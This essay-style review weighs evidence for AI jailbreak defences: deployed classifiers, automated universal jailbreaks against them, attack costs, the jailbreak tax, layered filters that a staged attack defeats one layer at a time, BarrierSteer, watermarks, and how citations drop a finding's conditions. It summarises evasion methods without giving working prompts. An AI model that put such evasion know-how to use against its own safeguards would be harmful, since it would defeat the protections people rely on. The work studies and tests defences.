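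Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for information about refusals across all traffic, computing costs, the accuracy of later monitoring and the number of customers with exemptions, and on Google for how well its probes work in live use. Anthropic has since said that ASL-3 proved feasible and that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons. Adoption is evidence that the drawbacks are tolerable, but not that the classifiers stop determined attackers.

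### Outside attacks and remaining gaps

Outsiders can test robustness more directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed the result and added mitigations. The institute recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a safeguard that judges each exchange separately can miss them. The result shows that thousands of hours of manual attempts are a poor guide to what automation can find. The attack took months of expert development, so it doesn't show that an amateur could break the classifiers.

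Other tests by the institute suggest that the safeguards make attacks slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute broke every leading model it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This difference is consistent with companies putting their strongest safeguards around a few catastrophic risks. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) adds that protection varied between companies.

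Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government issued an export control directive. Anthropic says the directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. The incident shows how soon outsiders can find a gap in a newly released system, though it is not evidence about the biology classifier.

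Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards also deliberately cover some threats less thoroughly than others. The company is less sure of stopping attackers who need only a little help, or who plan a kind of CBRN weapon it has not focused on. It does not aim to block every commonly available fact. An attacker could misuse a trusted customer's exemption, or steal the model's weights and run it without classifiers, but Anthropic considers both unlikely and has separate controls against them.

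The Gemini study has different gaps. It covers only cyberattack requests and examines only what users send, not what the model writes. A probe of this kind can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looks harmless.

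## How does a qualified finding come to be cited as a defence?

Anthropic and Google published their safeguards' error rates and remaining gaps along with their successes. People who cite a defence often leave such details out. Each omission may be minor, but several together can make a narrow laboratory result read like a recommendation to deploy the defence.

Defensive distillation shows how a qualified finding comes to be cited as a defence. Papernot and colleagues tested it on two networks against one existing attack, and the defence worked better on one of them. Their abstract gives only the better result, a fall in attack success to "less than 0.5% on a studied DNN" (deep neural network), and doesn't name the attack. It attributes the gain to a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients that attackers use. Carlini and Wagner undid that reduction the next year with a simple division. In their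 follow-up, Papernot and McDaniel worded the conclusion more carefully and named the two attack methods that distillation had stopped.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) states that distillation "improves resilience of a network to small perturbation in the images", omitting the earlier limit to particular attacks. It describes the later attacks only as ones that "are claimed to be successful", although Carlini and Wagner had published them well over a year before. It also notes that distillation can count as gradient masking, a way of hiding gradients from an attacker, but describes distillation separately because of its popularity.

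The finding then moves from the research literature into practical advice. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures. A 2024 copy of its countermeasures, CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*, recommends making models robust with techniques "such as adversarial training or network distillation". The entry probably means defensive distillation, since ordinary distillation transfers what a large network has learned to a smaller one. If so, the entry recommends a broken defence alongside one that has survived re-testing. The file also labels the links between this advice and two kinds of attack "almost-certain". The label probably expresses confidence in the links, not in the defence, but a hurried reader could easily misunderstand it.

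*Model Hardening*, a product documentation page from the AI security company Mindgard, gives nearly the same advice: "Adversarial training, network distillation." Educative's online course *Thwarting Adversarial Attacks* lists defensive distillation among the advanced techniques that "enhance model resilience". An open textbook published through eCampusOntario is more careful. It leaves out distillation and names three classes of defence that "have proved resilient": adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour.

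### Five citation errors

The errors in these and other citations fall into five groups. The findings in the table come from earlier sections, and the careless wording is invented.

| Error | What the research found | Careless citation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the threat model | A filter stopped four fixed attacks | "The filter stops prompt injection" |
| Treating an upper bound as an achieved result | Leaks fell to 0.8% when the rule knew the secret text in advance | "Filtering cuts leaks to 0.8%" |
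| Lending one system's evidence to a whole class | One company's classifiers flagged 0.05% of its traffic in a trial | "Classifiers rarely bother users" |
| Citing a defence without its later defeat | Distillation stopped one attack, and a modified version then succeeded 96.4% of the time | "Distillation makes networks robust" |
| Citing an idealised attack as proof that nothing works | An attacker with two oracles can remove any text watermark | "Watermarks are useless" |

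One sentence can contain several of these errors. The ATLAS entry, for example, omits both the threat model and the defeat. The error about idealised attacks makes defences look worse than they are, so a reader who is sceptical only of good news will miss it.

### Counts from medicine

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg measured how such errors spread in medical research. The study examined the belief that β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim, and the 675 citations they used to discuss it.

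Four papers with original data supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each, although across three of them 28 of the 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. Greenberg found no paper that rebutted the critical data, and later authors mostly didn't mention it.

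Greenberg also traced citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. A single review article lay on 63% of all the paths. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. The larger figure exaggerates how much support grew, because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites ten papers, there are 20 citations but 100 two-step paths. The growth in paths does show how most readers can come to reach the data through a single summary.

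Greenberg uses the term "citation diversion" for citing a paper but changing its meaning. One study had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. In "citation transmutation", a hypothesis comes to be treated as fact merely because people cite it. This happened to the idea that β amyloid appears before other damage. Of the 37 citations given in support of it, nine led to papers that contained nothing about the timing. Treating an upper bound as an achieved result is a similar error, because it also presents something possible as something shown.

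Greenberg tested whether neglect of the critical papers could explain the claim's authority by simulating a network in which authors who cited supportive evidence also cited comparable critical evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals and found biased or invented support in eight. The study covers only one claim in one speciality, and it examines why people believed the claim, not whether it was true.

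The best-known medical case is a five-sentence letter by Porter and Jick, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had found four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it, among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) counted 608 later citations. About 72% used the letter as evidence that patients treated with opioids rarely become addicted, and about 81% didn't mention that Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital.

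Porter and Jick's count may have been correct. But Jick later said they had not followed patients after discharge, so the letter contained no information about people who took opioids at home for months or years. Many of those who cited it may never have read it, because the journal's full archive went online only in 2010.

In an editorial about this analysis, Becker wrote that faulty reasoning and cognitive bias had contributed to the US opioid crisis. Commercial interests also played a large part. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (2024), Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues searched documents that companies had disclosed in lawsuits and found 3,666 that cited at least one of 15 scientific articles, including the 1980 letter, to support five inaccurate claims.

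Purdue, the company that sold OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited a letter and misstated how long its patients had been treated. An application to the US drug regulator listed the same letter as a reference but didn't discuss it. A case report about a single patient introduced "pseudoaddiction", the idea that someone who seems addicted may simply need more pain relief. A network of clinicians who treat homeless people later cited that report in its recommendations, and advised doctors to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid disorder. Gupta and colleagues show how these claims reached salespeople, regulators and independent guidelines, though they can't tell from their documents how many doctors changed their prescribing because of any one article.

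A similar pattern can form around a treatment. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation analysis of 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. The studies cited each other heavily, but only two citations were to an article that questioned whether the surgery works.

Researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often ordinary citations mislead. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all and another 11.1% were open to a different reading. There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety.

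### What carries over to machine learning

The same basic mechanism probably applies to AI research, because AI researchers also learn about much of the literature from abstracts and surveys, and a survey's one-sentence summary is easier to repeat than a table with four conditions.

Greenberg thought negative results spread poorly because not finding something leaves little more to write about. In machine learning, however, breaking a well-known defence is exciting, and attack papers such as Carlini and Wagner's have become famous. Specialists are therefore less likely to overlook a defeat than muscle researchers were to overlook the six critical papers. The distillation citations fit this view. Even the 2018 survey mentions the defeat, and the clearest omission is in a catalogue for practitioners. But fame may not be enough to correct an entrenched claim. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific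 myth debunking* argues that a bias towards citing such claims approvingly works against their critics.

AI researchers also usually have free access to the papers, so they have less excuse for citing one they haven't read as a defence. The code is often free too, so a sceptic can re-run the experiment.

The problem is also harder in AI because a defence can become much weaker as soon as someone invents a better attack, whereas the number of addicted patients in Porter and Jick's records could not change after 1980. A writer who called distillation promising in early 2016 cited the evidence fairly, but the same sentence was misleading by the end of that year.

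### Later citations of circuit breakers and two attack papers

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as protection even against powerful unseen attacks. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among training techniques and adds that models trained in such ways can remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. That caveat is correct but general, and to support it the paper cites work on jailbreaks of aligned models rather than the re-tests that broke circuit breakers.

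However, Tran and colleagues also trained circuit breakers on four models and tested them, which was more useful than adding a caveat. An adaptive attack succeeded in 49% to 68% of cases, compared with 62% to 74% against the undefended models. Tran and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned circuit breakers less carefully than Zou and colleagues did. Even so, a reader of these results would not conclude that circuit breakers stop adaptive attacks.

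Nasr and colleagues misdescribe how circuit breakers are trained, but the error matters less because they tested for themselves whether the defence works.

The theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand* is easy to cite too broadly. The paper's subtitle is *Impossibility of Strong Watermarking for Generative Models*, where a strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without clearly spoiling the text. Shortening this to "watermarking is impossible" drops the word "strong", which the theorem depends on. Delbianco and colleagues and Nemecek and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the theorem only as a limit on guarantees. Both teams study watermarks closely, so their care may not be typical of writers who need just one sentence on the subject.

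Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), which describes the open-source prompt-injection detector prompt-shield, overstates this result by reporting success rates above 90% "against twelve published defenses".

Munirathinam concludes that an attacker with access to gradients or a decision boundary can evade "any single-mechanism defense". But the results cover only twelve defences, none of which restricts what an agent can do, so they can't establish a rule about every defence. The conclusion also overstates the access an attacker needs, since the search attack used no gradients.

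Munirathinam is much more careful about prompt-shield itself. One of its detectors looks for passages that resemble known attacks, even when words have been replaced with synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 once the attacker knew its list of synonyms. Munirathinam put this result in the abstract and now describes the detector as useful only against attackers who have not adapted to it.

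The abstract also reports a more encouraging test, in which 20 attacks adapted to another detector all evaded that detector, but the complete system caught every one. The attacker had not adapted them to the complete system, so they were a static attack set for that system. Munirathinam fairly calls the support partial, but someone who cites the 20 out of 20 as an adaptive result would be omitting the threat model.

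### Is BarrierSteer ready for production?

BarrierSteer, the method that Tran and colleagues propose, shows how conditions can get lost even within a careful paper. After each token, it reads the model's internal state h and can correct it before the model continues. A small trained network b(h) gives positive values to states that resemble those in safe answers and negative values to those that resemble unsafe ones. When b(h) is negative, the method looks for the smallest change to the state's latest movement v such that the corrected movement u satisfies

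∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0,

where α sets the strength of the steering. With one such constraint, the solution is

u = v + ∇b(h) × max(0, −∇b(h) · v − αb(h)) / ‖∇b(h)‖².

The correction therefore moves in the direction in which b rises fastest, and only as far as necessary. It is computed with a formula rather than a search, so it takes about 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method.

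In the abstract, the theory's guarantees are properly qualified as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property", but they are also weaker than they sound. Under the theorem's assumptions, one step leaves at most e^(−α) of the original violation. The main experiments use α = 0.01, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per step. The theorem therefore does little to explain the protection seen in the experiments. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not bring a state into the safe region, and that a state which looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

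The table compares the undefended models with BarrierSteer and with whichever of the six other methods did best against the adaptive attack. GSM8K is a test of school-level mathematics.

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks that succeed, undefended | 19.5% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Static attacks that succeed, BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
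| Adaptive attacks that succeed, undefended | 70.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeed, BarrierSteer | 53.0% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 24.8% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeed, best other method | 32.0% | 66.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, undefended | 74.2% | 64.2% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
| GSM8K accuracy, BarrierSteer | 73.7% | 62.6% | 20.9% | 13.0% |

According to the abstract, BarrierSteer substantially reduces attack success, outperforms existing methods and preserves the model's usefulness. The claim about attack success is sound. The claim that it outperforms existing methods holds for static attacks on all four models, though that test used the same nine attack methods as the training data, and only the harmful requests were new. Under the adaptive attack, another method did better on Gemma but cut that model's GSM8K accuracy to 49.5%. BarrierSteer's 53% on Gemma is an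 average over training runs that varied widely.

The claim about usefulness does not hold for Qwen, whose mathematics score fell by almost half. The steering itself may not have caused the drop, since the score was just as low at a tenth of the strength and under three other steering methods. Still, a developer who relied on the abstract would not expect the drop.

In an appendix of questions and answers, Tran and colleagues ask whether BarrierSteer is production-grade and answer "Not yet," explaining that they tested only medium-sized open models. In another answer, they warn readers not to treat near-zero success by static attacks as proof of absolute robustness. These are the right questions, and few of the defence papers discussed so far answer them as clearly.

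However, Tran and colleagues follow the "Not yet" with evidence from another system. They write that Anthropic's second-generation classifiers show that detectors reading a model's internal states can be production-grade. But Anthropic's system blocks answers instead of steering them. Its result is good evidence that reading internal states can be accurate and take little compute in one company's system, but it provides little evidence about whether changing those states is safe. Tran and colleagues mostly distinguish reading from changing, though elsewhere they take the same result as a sign that learned safe regions may be strong enough to support "effective deployment-time interventions", which goes further than the evidence.

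On balance, the answer in BarrierSteer is honest but in the wrong place. Someone who needs one sentence about the paper will probably take it from the abstract, which includes neither "Not yet" nor the 53% figure.

### Why conditions disappear

Peer review gives authors a reason to simplify, because reviewers look for new methods and clear improvements, and a defence that its own designers have broken is hard to publish as an advance. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticised papers that presented speculation as explanation, failed to identify where their gains came from, or used misleading terms. They attributed these problems partly to the field's rapid growth and poor incentives.

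Safety results can also mislead when everyone cites them accurately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. A developer can therefore report a correct score and present a gain in general capabilities as progress in safety.

The field also rewards attacks, which is one reply to the worry about novelty, because researchers have often exposed weak defences eventually. But the correction usually appears in a separate paper while the original abstract stays unchanged, although authors can revise a preprint, as Munirathinam did. Rewarding attacks also tempts researchers to exaggerate them, for example by giving their own jailbreak far more tries than a rival's.

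Limited resources are a better reason for skipping some tests than others. Many academic groups could not afford a prize contest like the one Nasr and colleagues ran. But Tran and colleagues ran an existing adaptive attack in 30 to 40 minutes per model and training run, on two high-end processors. Their tests of mathematics and general knowledge took longer, at one to three hours. A team that has the resources to show that its defence preserves a model's usefulness can therefore usually run at least one adaptive attack.

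Designing an attack against a particular defence takes more time and skill, but Munirathinam, an independent researcher, did it with 20 inputs. A test that small can refute a broad claim of robustness but cannot support one.

Companies also have a reason to leave out conditions, since a short claim sells better than a qualified one. The opioid documents are an extreme case, in which salespeople had instructions for using a misleading citation. Nothing suggests that the distillation entries have a similar origin. Mindgard has co-published research on evading commercial guardrails, so its page looks more like a repeated mistake than an attempt to deceive. Such pages are reasonably brief, because an engineer who wants a list of countermeasures doesn't want a literature review. But one more clause, saying that distillation failed against later attacks, would save the engineer from building it.

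## When is a breakable defence still worth deploying?

A lock that a burglar can pick is still worth having because it keeps most people out, and developers can make the same argument for jailbreak filters and watermarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested, so companies that insisted on unbreakable defences would have to release their models with none.

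Supporters of partial defences say these defences stop casual misuse, make attacks harder, cause attackers to leave traces, give defenders more time, and protect better when layered. The evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

### Casual misuse

In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco (2026) attacked the two models with four families of automated jailbreak, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models re-checked every apparent success. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive, so someone who pastes in an old jailbreak will usually fail against these models.

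However, a jailbreak can spread more easily than lock-picking, because one expert's jailbreak may work for anyone who copies it. When FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked other models, it built some of its successful attacks from pieces that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. A breakable safeguard therefore stops casual misuse only while jailbreaks stay private or the company patches them quickly.

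### What an attack costs

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

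That is a large difference, but it applies to one toolkit used by a low-effort attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330 in queries once the method existed. Attackers can also share the expense, so a working jailbreak priced at $14,000 would cost 1,000 people $14 each.

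Measurements of expert time have the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to attack one model and seven hours to attack a later one, but it explains that the first attack was already public and the second had to be invented. Both worked about equally well once found. According to The Decoder, the institute later needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Needing six hours of expert work would deter a curious teenager but would hardly deter a criminal group.

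An attacker can also switch to another model, so making one model harder to attack reduces total harm only if the less guarded models are also less useful to the attacker. Better models are not automatically more resistant to attack. In data from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its robustness (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Davies attributes the gains in robustness mainly to companies' deliberate investment.

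### Does a jailbreak make the model less useful?

A jailbreak can succeed and still leave the attacker with a worse model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. If the original model answers a share B of the questions correctly, and the jailbroken model is right on a share J of those it answers, then

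jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B.

In "The Jailbreak Tax", all the attacks tried on mathematics got past the model's refusals, but the resulting loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. A defender could hope that attackers would have to use the attacks that greatly reduce accuracy.

More capable models have weakened that hope. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected the accuracy of five Claude models on five science benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models can decode ciphers that defeat weaker ones.

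The team helped the attacker somewhat by reporting, for each jailbreak and benchmark, the best of ten prompting strategies, which they could identify only because they had the correct answers. The benchmarks were also all multiple-choice. But in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%, so the loss may persist on more complicated work.

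But an attacker needs only one good jailbreak, so the average jailbreak matters less than the best one. The attack by Davies and colleagues evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Some complex ciphers also evaded the classifier often, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release) not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That recommendation seems right for the strongest models.

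### Traces and time

The $330 attack needed about 660,000 queries and triggered many flags. Davies and colleagues ran it from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and they expect repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. This is good evidence that a classifier can expose an attacker even when the attack gets past it, provided the company looks for patterns across many requests.

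Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. A customer who sends 1,000 of them would get half a flag on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a billion if the errors are independent. In practice the errors are correlated, because a virologist's questions resemble one another and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge others. A company that closed accounts based only on the number of flags would tend to shut out people with legitimate reasons to ask, so a person should review the conversations before the company closes an account.

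A defence also gains time if the operator can repair it. After the US government's directive of 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users because it could not verify their nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers only that one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier will block new ones.

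Patches need testing too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI has committed to reproducing, mitigating and retesting reported jailbreaks, and to continuing an automated search for new ones while the model is in use.

A defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it delays misuse. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can use it. Software companies could use this time to fix vulnerabilities, for example. But the institute also cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to eight months, and developers cannot patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Safeguards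 on closed models may therefore delay misuse of a given capability by less than a year.

### Why three layers may be no better than one

Companies usually combine several defences, such as refusal training, a filter on requests and another on answers. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through. If the same attacks defeat all three, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

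Most real systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that a share f of attacks beats every layer, while each layer stops the others independently and still lets through 10% of attacks overall. Each layer must then let through a share r = (0.1 − f)/(1 − f) of those other attacks, and n layers together let through

f + (1 − f)rⁿ.

| Attacks that beat every layer (invented figures) | Let through by one layer | Let through by three | Let through by five |
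|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If just one attack in a hundred beats every layer, three layers let through about eleven times as many attacks as they would if the layers failed independently, and adding two more layers barely helps. A developer can find a weak layer by testing each one separately, but can measure how often they all fail at once only by testing them together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include the large AI companies, describes testing controls both ways.

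These percentages also hold only for a fixed mix of attacks. An adaptive attacker will use more of whatever gets through, and learns faster if the system reveals which layer refused. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can hear when each dial is right needs at most 30 tries. An attacker who knows which layer blocked an attempt can likewise defeat the layers one at a time. Without that information, the attacker has to get past every layer before seeing any sign of progress.

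*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study led by FAR.AI, tested attacks on an open model with one filter for requests and another for answers. On requests related to catastrophic harm, the strongest conventional attack succeeded 0% of the time. A staged attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could tell which layer had refused. When the team developed the staged attack on a different set of filters and then transferred it, it succeeded 33% of the time.

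The defence in these tests was stricter than most products could be, since it refused 15% of harmless requests. But its filters were small open models, and the 71% is for the best of four versions of the attack, with 40 attempts per request. To get the 33%, the team also used some extra access, choosing the most promising candidates by checking them against the target's individual filters. Neither figure is an estimate for a commercial system.

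The transfer result is still evidence that different filters can share weaknesses. It is also worrying for monitoring, because the attacker needs only about 40 queries to the real target for each request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever layer issues them, and keeping the filter models private. Uniform refusals are easy to implement and stop the attacker from learning which layer blocked a request, but they don't make the layers fail independently. For that, developers need filters that differ in training data or in what they examine.

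### Is some harm unavoidable?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that stronger filters may never bring harm to zero. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers rarer but never impossible. A filter may then query the model at most q times per request before selecting an output. Under these conditions, they state that there is a constant c_q such that, for every filter of this kind,

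share of harmful answers ≥ c_q > 0.

The argument holds only if the filter must select one of the model's own answers. A filter that can return a fixed refusal can always reach zero by refusing everything, but that would make the product useless.

The constant may also be tiny. Suppose a model answers some prompt harmfully 30% of the time, and a filter with perfect judgement draws 16 answers and returns a safe one if there is one. It fails only when all 16 are harmful, which happens with probability 0.3¹⁶, or about four in a billion. The constant can be substantial only if the filter often can't recognise harm. The paper's theorems get a substantial constant from specially constructed cases, including one in which a cryptographic function hides which answers are harmful. The theorems show that such cases can exist, but they don't show that ordinary requests resemble them.

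Dutt and colleagues also ran experiments with filters that score answers mainly by keywords. For the largest model in their main results, the share of answers labelled harmful fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. For the smallest, it fell from 42% to 28% and then 26%. The largest model's rate was still falling, by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, although Dutt and colleagues describe the results as a plateau above zero.

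The labels also came from keywords. If a keyword rule wrongly marks 9% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured harm rate will be 9% even when the true rate is zero. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that the measured floors are not definitive lower bounds. Their argument is a fair reason to distrust anyone who promises zero harm from filtering, but an operator can't use it to judge whether the remaining harm is large enough to matter.

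### When a weak defence makes things worse

The lock comparison leaves out what people do because they trust the lock. Let s be the share of attacks that get past a defence, and suppose that trusting it leads a company to a riskier release, which would cause k times as much harm if nothing guarded it. Compared with a cautious release without the defence, the harm changes by a factor of

s × k.

Suppose a company believes its filter lets through 1% of attacks and accepts a release with k = 50, expecting to halve the harm. If adaptive attackers actually get through 10% of the time, the harm will instead be five times as great as before.

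Anthropic could release Fable 5 to the public only because of its safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, initially went only to a small number of trusted partners. To allow for errors, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would let through only requests in this safety margin.

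Anthropic says the Amazon bypass was of this minor kind because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the safeguard's failure increased risk only slightly, and the suspension was a disruptive response to it. The government took a different view at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Restricting access this way relies less on classifiers but makes most people wait.

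A common measure of severity could make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic has drafted one with industry partners for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The measure rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

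This makes sense for judging one incident, but the baseline includes other companies' models. If a rival's poorly guarded model can do the same thing, a company may rate its own failure as harmless, and the rival can later make the same argument. Standards could then drift, without anyone intending it, towards those of the least protected model.

Trusting a weak detector can also harm innocent people. Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, and its watermark detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing. If the detector catches 80% of the chatbot essays, it flags 80 of them and 9 human-written ones, so about 10% of the accusations are false. Now suppose the cheating students edit their essays and the detection rate drops to 17%, as it did for OpenAI's detector when a quarter of the words were changed. The detector then flags 17 chatbot essays and the same 9 human-written ones, so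 about 35% of the accusations are false, even though the false-positive rate hasn't changed.

### Which uses can tolerate a break?

A breakable defence is worth deploying when each failure does limited harm and nobody takes a greater risk because the defence is there. A spam filter meets this test, as does a watermark that a developer uses to keep its own model's text out of future training data. An extra classifier also meets it if the developer would have released the model anyway and the classifier doesn't hinder too many ordinary users.

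A hosted model with dangerous capabilities is a harder case. Classifiers can still be reasonable if the company plans for periods when a working jailbreak exists, watches for patterns across requests and can patch or withdraw the model. Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards rely on this kind of plan. It would not work if a single answer could cause a catastrophe, because detection would come too late. A company should restrict who can use such a capability until a safeguard can prevent even isolated failures.

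Open-weight models with dangerous capabilities shouldn't depend on a breakable safeguard, because the developer can't see attacks on downloaded copies or repair those copies. A school or employer shouldn't punish anyone based only on an AI-text detector's result. It can use the result as a reason to ask for drafts or talk to the person, as long as it accepts that the detector may be wrong.

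## What evidence should a claimed fix have to show?

A company can reasonably deploy a defence that attackers will sometimes break, but only if it knows roughly how often that will happen and how the defence affects ordinary users. Few published claims include both. Researchers have proposed ways to evaluate defences at different stages between a laboratory finding and a working product, and these proposals can be combined into a standard with four grades.

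| Grade | Test | What one may then say | What would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism shown | Change the suspected cause and compare the result with a control, naming any oracles | "The failure arises here", or "a perfect detector would cut harm this far" | The effect does not appear on other models, or the control has the same effect |
| Oracle removed | Run the whole defence on new inputs, without labels or advance knowledge, and compare it with no defence | "It cuts these attacks from A to B, with these side effects" | Error rates are clearly worse on other realistic inputs |
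| Adaptive attack survived | Let capable attackers who know the defence try to break it | "Attackers with this knowledge and effort succeeded this often" | Someone does clearly better within the stated threat model |
| Field performance monitored | Measure attacks, errors and repairs in the product, against limits set beforehand | "In this product and period, failures stayed within these limits" | Failures exceed a limit, monitoring stops, or the product changes without a new test |

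Two surveys match claims to evidence in this way. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) proposes a ladder on which a few chosen examples show only that something is feasible in those cases, while a controlled benchmark supports a comparison on that benchmark. It adds that a large benchmark may compare two systems more precisely than a small deployment can, but that the deployment is better evidence about real conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, separates evidence about predictions, behaviour and continued operation, because a system that was safe once may not stay safe.

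### Mechanism shown

A researcher can show the mechanism behind a failure by changing its suspected cause and checking that the failure changes too, and that a similar change elsewhere has little effect. Oracles are acceptable for this grade of evidence if the paper names them. A defence can work without anyone knowing why, so a developer may skip this grade and start by testing the whole defence.

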